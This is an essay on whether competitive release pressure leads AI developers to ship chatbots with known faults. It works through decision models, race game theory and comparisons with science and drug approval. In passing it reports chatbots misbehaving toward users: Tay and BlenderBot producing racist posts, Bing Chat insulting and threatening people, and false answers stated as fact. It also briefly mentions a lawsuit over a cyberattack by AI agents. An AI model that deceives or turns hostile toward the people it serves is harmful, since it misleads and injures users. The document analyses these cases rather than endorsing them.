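# Competitive release pressure as the reason AI developers ship known failure modes

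## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

AI developers have repeatedly released products with known failure modes, meaning types of bad behaviour that another product had already shown in public or that the developer's own testers had seen before launch. In some cases, a competitor's product had shown the same fault a few weeks earlier. A common explanation is release pressure, which is the disadvantage a developer expects if it launches later than it could, because a rival has launched or is about to.

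Versions of this explanation are common in writing on AI risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, makes the stronger claim that competition will likely push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harm is probable. Supporting this stronger claim requires evidence of what developers know and separate evidence of why they act.

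### The launches of 2022 and 2023

The first group of cases is four product launches in about four months. All four products ran on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Such a program makes errors because a series of likely words can form a false statement. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

- **Mid-November 2022.** Meta released Galactica, a language model for science whose training data included 48 million papers. It took the public demo down on 17 November, after three days, amid an outcry over text that sounded plausible and was wrong, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).
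- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".
- **7 February 2023.** Microsoft (2023) opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chat feature, Bing Chat. "A race starts today," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the event, which Michigan Public (2023) covered.
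- **21 March 2023.** Google began to open its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, announced it with a sample answer in which Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong.

When Bard opened, the public had known for four months that chatbots gave false answers, and Google's own announcement of Bard had included one. Earlier chatbots had misbehaved in other ways. According to a January 2023 Washington Post report, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after users prompted it into racist and antisemitic posts. Meta's BlenderBot made racist comments in August 2022, and Meta left it up.

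The order of events is weak evidence on its own. ChatGPT fits the claim least well, because the only earlier product on this list had just failed in public, so OpenAI was not responding to a rival's visible success.

### What it means to have known

A developer can be said to know of a failure at four levels:

- The failure is visible in a rival's product.
- The developer's own testers have seen it in the developer's own system.
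- The finding has reached the people who approve the launch.
- Those people understand how severe it is: how often it occurs, under what conditions, and what it does to users.

Large companies can lose information between any of these levels. Testers may write a report that nobody senior reads, or a manager may soften it before passing it up. The dispute over Bard is about whether a Google director did the latter when she changed her reviewers' written risk evaluation.

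It matters just as much whether a developer knew how severe a failure would be or only that it could happen. Microsoft's account of its safety work, *The new Bing* (2023), describes extensive red teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) of GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat, in work that began in the late summer of 2022. Microsoft writes that it learned during the public preview that very long chats could end in replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or out of keeping with Bing's intended tone. It then capped the number of exchanges per session. If that account is right, Microsoft knew that its chatbot could misbehave but not how badly long conversations would go. However, that is also the account most favorable to Microsoft, and a New York Times investigation of April 2023, republished by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over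 caution*, reported that ethicists inside the company had raised concerns about the technology months before launch.

### Competing explanations and their predictions

The release-pressure claim is about motive, and it competes with other explanations for why a developer released a flawed product: the developer didn't know about the flaw, accepted the risk, had too little time to test, had no fix available, or had motives that would operate without a rival. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies evidence within a single case by how much it can prove. Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing does not refute it. A straw-in-the-wind test only makes an explanation somewhat more or less plausible.

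A record that the approvers had heard of the failure before launch is a hoop test for accepted risk, meaning that it is necessary but not sufficient evidence. A memo in which they agreed to launch with the failure because a named rival would otherwise take the market would be smoking-gun evidence of release pressure. Few executives write such memos, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

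If a developer did not know about a failure, its test reports should contain nothing resembling it, and its staff's messages after launch should show surprise. Ignorance is not a tenable explanation for false answers in general after November 2022, because every developer since Galactica has had reason to know that chatbots state falsehoods. It is still possible for narrower failures, so whether it is tenable depends on how specifically the failure is described. For example, a developer may well not have known that its own chatbot loses its intended tone after a very long session.

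Accepted risk means that the people who approved the launch knew of the failure and judged it tolerable. If so, we would expect to find warnings, dated before the launch, that managers overruled, and precautions aimed at the specific fault. The launches of 2022 and 2023 had some such precautions. OpenAI listed ChatGPT's limitations and called the product a research preview, Microsoft used a waiting list, and Google called Bard an experiment and capped the length of its conversations.

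However, a developer that believes in iterative deployment will ship known faults even without competitors. Under this policy, a developer releases imperfect systems early and corrects them from experience with real users. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a step in its iterative deployment and asked users for feedback on problems it did not yet know about.

Lack of time leaves different evidence: unfinished tests, testers' requests for more time, and failures found late because they are rare or need unusual conditions. A fault that any tester would find within an hour does not fit this explanation. Release pressure can lead developers to ship a failure in this way without anybody knowingly accepting it, since an early deadline may leave testers no chance to find it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical paper on safety tests, argues that competition leaves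 developers limited time for testing, but describes the evidence for such dynamics in the market at the time as "tentative".

If a failure has no fix, it should appear in the products of hurried and careful developers alike and persist through later versions. Hallucination fits this pattern well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that a model will make errors after its initial training on text, even if the text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores reward guessing. OpenAI had described a related difficulty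 in 2022: training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

The lack of a fix explains why the fault was still there, but not why the company launched, since a company can always hold a product back.

Growth, user engagement and investors' expectations would push a developer to release early even if it had no competitors. If these motives explain the releases, developers should make similar decisions when no rival is launching anything, and their internal arguments should be about usage, revenue and fundraising, with competitors seldom mentioned. In the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, Noam Shazeer, a founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, said engagement rose by more than 30 percent the first time he applied user feedback, which is a reason to get a product to users early whether or not it has rivals. When California sued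 OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by its AI agents, Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety". That charge, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), does not mention a competitor.

Microsoft is a mixed case. Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready, months before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted that decision. But Microsoft's executives hoped to overtake Google in search, and that ambition is hard to separate from a wish for growth.

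Some of these explanations exclude one another and some do not, a distinction that *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) credits to the political scientist Sherry Zaks. The people who approved a release cannot have both accepted a failure and been unaware of it. But a fault can have no fix and the developer can also be unwilling to wait because of a rival's launch, so proof of one explanation is no evidence against the other.

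### The counterfactual

The claim that a rival caused a release means that, without the rival, the developer would have waited or fixed the fault first. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that where experiments are impossible there are only two ways to test a causal claim. Researchers can imagine what would have happened without the cause, or they can look for real cases that are similar but lack the cause. Nobody can check the imagined case with much confidence. Real comparison cases may differ in other ways, and researchers may then mistake the effect of another difference for the effect of the rival.

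Fearon advised making the imagined case as explicit and defensible as possible. For Google in early 2023, "no rival" could mean that OpenAI never released ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT met the same tepid public response as BlenderBot. The second case is easier to reason about because it leaves the technology and the companies as they were.

A race among developers is poor evidence for the claim by itself. Every large developer since late 2022 has had rivals, so the existence of rivals cannot explain why one launch went ahead with a known fault while another waited. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, and anyone who thinks it did in a particular setting has to show that it did. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) described direct empirical evidence as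 limited, and their own comes from a laboratory game.

Close timing between releases is not much better evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Google introduced new models within days of the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve to answer a competitor's advance. The sequence fits that theory, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found no public evidence that confirms it. Even if the theory is true, these models were not necessarily tested less, since time in reserve might have allowed more testing.

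A change within one company is stronger evidence than a difference between companies, which could arise simply because some companies are bolder than others. Within one company, much else stays the same, including the reputation at stake and many of the people. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020, but three people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times that the company had deemed it too risky to release. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out, Google released Bard.

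Other objections remain. Models and filters had three years to improve, and ChatGPT's success showed that the public would put up with a chatbot's errors and that there might be a business in it. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, thought that Google had earlier lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that after ChatGPT it might see a threat to its core business. Seeing an opportunity and responding to a threat are separate motives. A company that has merely learned that chatbots are popular would still launch if the rival vanished, whereas a company under release pressure would have less reason to hurry. The strongest before-and-after evidence is a change in a company's review rules within weeks of a rival's launch, together with a stated reason, because the model and its filters are unlikely to have improved much in so short a time.

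### How far to trust each kind of source

Documents from before a launch deserve the most weight, because their writers did not yet know how it would turn out. But the public sees only a selection of them, through leaks or lawyers' requests, and employees sometimes write memos to protect themselves. In an internal email quoted in the report that Communications Today republished, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems that the company could fix later. The email is good evidence of an attitude at Microsoft, but because he sent it in March 2023, a month after the Bing preview opened, it is weaker evidence of why Bing Chat launched when it did.

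Sworn testimony comes next. Witnesses risk perjury charges and face cross-examination, but they speak years after the events, and lawyers choose the questions. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had deployed in India before a safety board evaluated it. OpenAI's lawyers then had her agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was superior to that of Musk's company xAI.

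A company's own postmortem draws on logs and test results that no outsider has. But the company also decides what to publish, and it has legal and commercial reasons to describe a failure as a surprise. A year after Galactica, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations and that the model was never meant to be a product. She was attributing much of the trouble to the audience's expectations. An admission that hurts the company, such as a statement that its testers had flagged the problem, is more credible than the explanation around it.

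Anonymous insiders can describe conversations that left no written record. But people who lost an argument have more reason to call a reporter than people who won it, and readers cannot judge how close a source was to the decision. Many press reports mix kinds of evidence, so it helps to assess each kind separately. The New York Times drew on 15 current and former employees, but it also reviewed internal documents and a recording, which rank higher as evidence.

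Allegations in lawsuits are the weakest kind of evidence. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for claims they have yet to prove. However, lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents and executives to testify, which may produce the strongest evidence.

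All five kinds of evidence are biased toward launches that go wrong, because uneventful launches produce no leaks, postmortems or lawsuits. If a developer overrules its testers before ten launches and two of them go wrong, the public will probably hear about the two warnings that proved correct and nothing about the other eight. Launches that a developer quietly postponed to repair a fault are even harder to see. Researchers who use AI incident databases face a similar problem, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the key limitations of that approach.

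The absence of evidence is informative only where a search would have found evidence if it existed. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* uses an example from the political scientists Bennett and Checkel, in which a person who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that the pocket is empty. A complete launch file that was produced under a court order and contained no warning would be evidence of this kind, but a lack of press stories about a launch that went smoothly would not.

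## Why a race can lead a well-informed developer to release a flawed product

A developer can know that its product has a fault, understand how serious the fault is, and still do best for itself by launching. This can happen without anyone in the company being reckless, as long as waiting would hurt the company more than it would help.

### The decision rule

A developer ships now when the cost of delay exceeds the fall in its own expected loss from failure. The expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by what the failure would cost the developer, for example in lost customers and legal claims. Suppose a delay of *w* weeks costs *D* per week and lowers the chance of failure from *p* to *q*, and a failure costs *L*. The developer ships when

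*w* × *D* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*

Suppose a company's testers find a fault in a chatbot that is nearly ready to launch. Eight more weeks of work would cut the chance of a public failure from 60% to 30%, and a failure would cost the company $400 million. Waiting would therefore save the company an expected $120 million (30% of $400 million).

If a rival has already launched, customers are signing up with it every day, and each week of delay costs the company $20 million. An eight-week delay would cost $160 million, so the company ships. Without a rival, a delay only postpones some revenue, which costs $5 million a week, or $40 million over eight weeks, so the company waits. The fault, the testers' report and the company's attitude to risk are the same in both cases. Only the cost of delay differs, and the company ships once that cost passes $15 million a week.

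If a failure does $1 billion of harm in total, including harm to the company, waiting is worth $300 million and is the right choice with or without a rival. The company ships because it bears only 40% of that harm, and other people bear the rest. If it bore a little more than 53%, waiting would save it over $160 million, and it would wait despite the rival. The bad launch in this example therefore has two causes, the rival and the harm that the company doesn't pay for, and removing either one would make the company wait.

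The other explanations for a flawed launch change the same numbers in different ways. A developer that does not know about the fault will greatly underestimate the chance of failure. A developer that badly wants growth may value releasing a week earlier at more than $15 million even without competitors. And if nobody knows how to fix the fault, which was largely true of hallucination, delay leaves the chance of failure at 60%, so the company either ships at once or drops the product.

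### What a rival's public failure changes

When a rival's product fails in public, a developer learns about both its own product and the public, and the two lessons can favor opposite decisions about release.

If the two products work in similar ways, the rival's failure is evidence that the developer's product will fail too. Suppose the company in the example raises its estimated chance of failure from 60% to 90% and still expects eight weeks of work to halve it. Waiting would then reduce the expected loss by 45% of $400 million, or $180 million. That is more than the $160 million cost of delay, so the company waits, although it would have shipped at the earlier estimate.

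However, the company has also seen how users reacted to the rival's mistakes. If they laughed and kept using the product, the company may expect a failure to cost it $200 million instead of $400 million. Waiting then saves only $90 million, so the company ships, even though it now thinks failure is more likely. Google, for example, expected a low penalty because it believed users would forgive an "experiment."

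In late 2022, false statements led Meta to withdraw its Galactica demo but did not stop ChatGPT, launched within weeks, from becoming a success. A developer that watched both launches had good reason to expect false answers from its own chatbot, but much less reason than before to fear them. So proof that a developer knew of a rival's failure does not show whether that knowledge made it more or less willing to release its own product. We would also need to know how much the developer thought the failure had hurt the rival.

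### A formal model of the race

In the example, the rival's launch is fixed, but a real rival is making the same calculation. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race in which all the competitors choose at the same time. They were thinking of a race to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be very powerful, but they intended the model to apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

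Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. When *μ* is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by reducing its precautions.

The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

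Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of *n* identical teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its precautions slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to that team. But the reduction also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

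The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *μ* = 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity predictably raise the risk here, but the effect of knowledge is less obvious. A team that knows it is weak can win only by skimping on safety. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins. Its level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*, so it takes less care when the second team is close behind.

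Extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five.

Some of this fits product launches well. Precautions take time, and a close competitor's launch makes that time more valuable. Once rivals' products are public, developers have a fairly good idea of what those rivals can do. Enmity also has a commercial meaning, since a company whose main business is under threat loses more from a rival's success than one entering a new market.

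Other assumptions in the model also fit chatbots badly. The model's race ends when one team wins, but Google released Bard months after ChatGPT and wasn't shut out. The model ignores the losing teams' precautions because those teams never launch anything, whereas in early 2023 the company that was behind was about to release a product with a known fault. A launch is also usually reversible, as Meta showed with Galactica. Most importantly, the model's disaster is equally bad for everyone, but when a chatbot's failure embarrasses its maker, rivals are unharmed and may gain customers. This gives each company a reason for care that the model leaves out. The model's percentages therefore don't apply to chatbots, though the effect of a close competitor may well apply.

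### When both companies would rather wait

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't keep cutting safety to get there first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make companies in older industries bear more of the harm from their failures. In the invented example, that would mean raising the company's share of the harm from 40% to above 53%.

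They expected these forces to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Developers have trouble measuring the risks of their own systems and may be overconfident. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and regulators may lack the technical knowledge to write good rules.

Competition can then produce a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them take care, but each does better by rushing. The chatbot example shows how, with one more invented number. Suppose that a company that launches while its rival waits wins $100 million of business from the rival. Adding up the costs of delay and the expected losses from failure, and subtracting that prize, gives the company's expected cost in each case:

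| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | $160 million | $280 million |
| **Company ships** | $140 million | $240 million |

Shipping is cheaper for the company whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same costs, so both ship, and each expects to lose $240 million. Both companies understand the consequences of shipping, and both would have preferred that neither ship, which would have reduced each company's expected loss to $160 million.

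Askell and colleagues listed five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that the other company will also take care. The other four are changes to the payoffs: more to gain when both take care, less to lose from being the only careful one, less to gain from exploiting a careful rival, and more to lose when neither takes care. If the prize for launching alone fell to $50 million, for example, the company would wait if it thought the rival was more than about 57% likely to wait too, instead of shipping regardless. Proposals for coordinated slowing therefore emphasize whether companies can believe each other.

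The paper acknowledges how much its argument depends on its assumptions. First movers do not always have an advantage, because later entrants can copy their research and learn from their experience of the market. Some business research finds that entering late is more often the better position. If that were true of chatbots, *D* in the decision rule would be small and a rival's launch would change little. The paper also notes that a race to stay ahead may never end, and that a leader far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed. Companies may also take too little care without deciding to, because they failed to foresee the consequences. The paper treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which its authors considered a worst case and did not believe.

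### Newer models

Recent theoretical work models choices that companies revise as the race goes on, rather than a single choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Meanwhile a safety threshold, which represents things like the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate they cannot affect. In the pattern the paper describes, the firm behind always races. The leader goes a certain distance past the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause when they are only a little past the threshold but race when they are far past it.

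This is closer than the 2013 model to what happened in 2023, since the firm that is behind has no reason to slow down for safety, while the leader may have one. But the firms in the model choose how quickly to build more capable systems, whereas a company choosing a launch date may already have built its system and be deciding whether to test it for another two months.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also complicates the claim that knowledge is dangerous. It finds that two firms in this kind of race have more trouble pacing themselves when they can hide their capabilities. The difference probably comes from repetition. In a race with a single choice, information about a rival can only help a team decide how far to cut its precautions. When firms compete repeatedly, each can hold back on condition that the other does, but only if it can see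 what the other is doing. Product launches are repeated and much about them is public, but outsiders can't see how much testing preceded them, so a company has little way to reward a rival's caution.

The main contribution of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is to separate the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. In the worked example, impatience roughly corresponds to the $40 million that delay costs without a rival, and harm to others to the $180 million gap between what waiting is worth to everyone and what it is worth to the company. The contest roughly corresponds to the $120 million that a rival adds to the cost of delay, which is the only part that would disappear if there were no rival. Attributing all the haste to competition therefore overstates its effect.

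*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is harder to apply to launches. It assumes two identical players, which it treats as consistent with a race between the United States and China, and it fixes the rate at which both learn to make their systems safe. The model therefore leaves out the decision at issue here, which is how much a developer invests in safety before a launch.

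### A race in the laboratory

None of these models is evidence of how people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han tested people's behavior with a game in which pairs of participants chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Each player's own risk of a setback rose in proportion to how often they made unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

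*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as the players. In any single round, the unsafe choice earns a player more than the safe one, whatever the opponent does. Its only drawback is the chance of losing everything at the end.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most consistent pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. Players who were ahead also tended to be more careful, but this result was barely significant in one version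 of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

If the result holds up, it doesn't fit the decision rule well, because somebody who followed the rule would take more care as the risk of failure rose. These players seem to have paid more attention to what the other person was doing, which suggests that rivalry can make people take risks without carefully weighing the consequences. But the researchers found this pattern after their planned tests had failed, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment. Every participant also had an opponent, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks with a rival than without one, which is the comparison that matters for release pressure.

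### Scientists racing to publish

The best measurements of racing come from outside AI. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. Racing is unusually easy to measure in this field because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records when each team collected its data and when it submitted the result. The archive also scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the data show.

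Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they used each project's promise as a proxy, reasoning that the most promising projects attract the most rivals. They estimated how promising each of 20,434 structures had looked by predicting its citations from facts available beforehand. Structures at the 90th percentile of promise were about 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th, compared with a base rate of about 6%. Teams also finished the more promising structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

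Important proteins may be harder to work on, which could also explain the pattern. To test this, Hill and Stein turned to structural genomics groups, which receive federal money to map a wide variety of proteins and have less interest in publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the pattern should be just as strong in these groups, but it was weaker. The difference between the two kinds of group implies that competition speeds up the promising projects by over four months, or about 20%, and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

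A further check compared human proteins with proteins from other species. Human proteins attract more races, probably because they matter more for medicine, but they are no more complex. That extra competition went with projects about two months shorter and 0.2 standard deviations worse. Finally, scientists in several fields took part in a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive an imaginary project was. Those told that competition was intense said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

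When Hill and Stein simply compared structures that ended up in a race with those that did not, they found almost no difference in quality, which fits less well with the other results. They attribute this to noise, because scientists respond to the races they fear, and many of those never happen. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the finding about quality depends on their indirect measures of competition.

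The advantage of finishing first was also modest. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine, reports that projects in second place were nearly 20% less likely to reach a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. Scientists apparently rush even when the runner-up keeps most of the reward. This suggests that release pressure doesn't require a winner-take-all market, which is relevant to AI because the second company to launch can still build a large business.

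The study also fits the idea of accepted risk fairly well, because scientists can see how detailed their data are before they submit a structure. It can't show how a company behaves when it has separate testers and managers, or when a failure would hurt strangers. The main cost that Hill and Stein found was duplicated work. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment, at a total cost of between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 by their central estimate. These biologists also worked largely in secret and had to guess at their rivals' progress, whereas an AI developer can try a competitor's product on the day it comes out.

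### Drug reviews near a deadline

Studies of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separate the effects of time pressure from those of rivalry, because the agency has no competitor. In 1992 it gained the power to collect fees from drug companies and in return agreed to review deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

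In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA immediately objected, saying it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that a deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, also argued that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If he was right, there would be few other drugs to compare with those approved near the deadline.

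Carpenter published revised figures that July, summarised in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the agency's most severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted that he had left out four or five severe warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

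The revised percentages amount to only roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of disputed cases can noticeably change the result. The gap survived the correction but shrank from nearly fivefold to threefold.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later reached the same conclusion in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. They found that drug approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspected that the damage occurs at the very end of a review, when officials should be discussing the warning label and how to manage the drug's risks.

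Their explanation for the haste applies to AI better than the numbers do. Everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the punishment, a loss of funding, is certain and quick. The harm from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. A developer choosing a launch date is in a similar position. It can see a rival gaining users each week, but it has to guess the benefit of more testing, because the failure that testing would prevent may never happen. In terms of the decision rule, the company knows the cost of delay far better than it knows the reduction in the chance of failure, and managers may give more weight to the cost of delay for that reason.

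The comparison is limited because the FDA judges other companies' products, earns no profit from approving them, and works to a timetable set by law. Difficult drugs may also be more likely both to take reviewers up to the deadline and to cause trouble later. Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching similar drugs, but they acknowledged the usual limits of studies without random assignment. If their conclusion is correct, it also weakens the case for blaming rivals in particular, because a launch date set to please investors could do the same damage as one set to answer a competitor.

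### Selling software first and fixing it later

Software, unlike drugs and protein structures, is cheap to repair. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) uses a mathematical model, with no measurements, to analyse how this affects release dates. A company pays once to develop a patch and can then give it to any number of customers at almost no extra cost. It therefore has a reason to release a product early with more bugs and repair it once the market has grown. The more it invests in patching, the earlier it can launch.

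When Arora and colleagues added a second company to their model, the company whose product customers valued more always released earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more bugs at first, and it spent more on fixing them afterwards. The companies in the model knew about their bugs, so the earlier release was due to competition rather than ignorance.

But in the model, an early launch can be good for society. In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, because customers lose the use of the product while they wait. The chatbot example above ignored that loss. If eight weeks of early use were worth more than $300 million to the public, shipping with the fault would be the right decision for society as a whole. Developers that defend iterative deployment make a similar argument, and whether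 it succeeds depends on how bad the failure is and whether it harms people who get no benefit from the product.

Developers can repair chatbots quickly because they run the software on their own computers and can change it for every user at once, as Microsoft did when it limited the length of Bing conversations. According to *Patching the Cloud*, a company that hosts its own software also bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves. But the case for fixing flaws later depends on a fix existing. Microsoft had one for long conversations, whereas developers could reduce hallucination but not eliminate it. A patch also cannot reverse harm that a user has already suffered.

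There is some evidence that competition affects repairs as well as releases. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared security flaws shared by different numbers of software companies. How long a company took to issue a patch depended on how many direct competitors, and how many companies in other markets, had the same flaw. AI developers often share flaws with their competitors because their models work in similar ways. However, the study measured how fast companies repaired flaws after release and has no data on which flaws they knew about when they shipped.

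## What Microsoft had been told before it released Bing Chat

Microsoft had warnings from its own staff, from users in India and from its partner OpenAI before it opened the Bing Chat preview on 7 February 2023. This makes Bing Chat a useful case for testing whether developers ship failures out of ignorance. But the warnings concerned different failures. A company can know that its chatbot will give false answers without knowing that it will insult people, and Bing Chat did both.

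### Objections from Microsoft's staff

The earliest of these warnings date from around May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. According to the New York Times investigation that Communications Today republished, ethicists and other Microsoft employees wrote several documents describing their fears about a chatbot the company was planning. They thought its technology could fill Facebook groups with false stories, make people worse at thinking critically, and weaken the shared facts that society relies on. These predictions concerned the technology's effects on society. A product manager could not have used them to identify specific faults to look for, and none of them described anything like a chatbot threatening its users.

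Some staff made the narrower objection that a search engine was a particularly bad place for the chatbot because it sometimes gave untrue details, according to one person with direct knowledge of the conversations who spoke to the Times. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that the company had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results. Her reply is better evidence than the anonymous account because it means Microsoft knew about false answers and had built a partial remedy before launch.

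The ethicists were also losing influence. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team, which advised product leaders, into other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it raced to launch. Three people involved said ethics experts got no answer when they asked what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems, but Crampton disputed this, saying key people did have access to the training data. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own guidelines.

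After the launch, the remaining ethicists recorded worries that users could become too dependent on Bing Chat, be misled by wrong answers, or mistake it for a human. Hostility is missing from this list too, although the Times may have chosen only a few examples. Microsoft laid off the team in mid-March 2023. Crampton said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

### A hostile chatbot called Sydney

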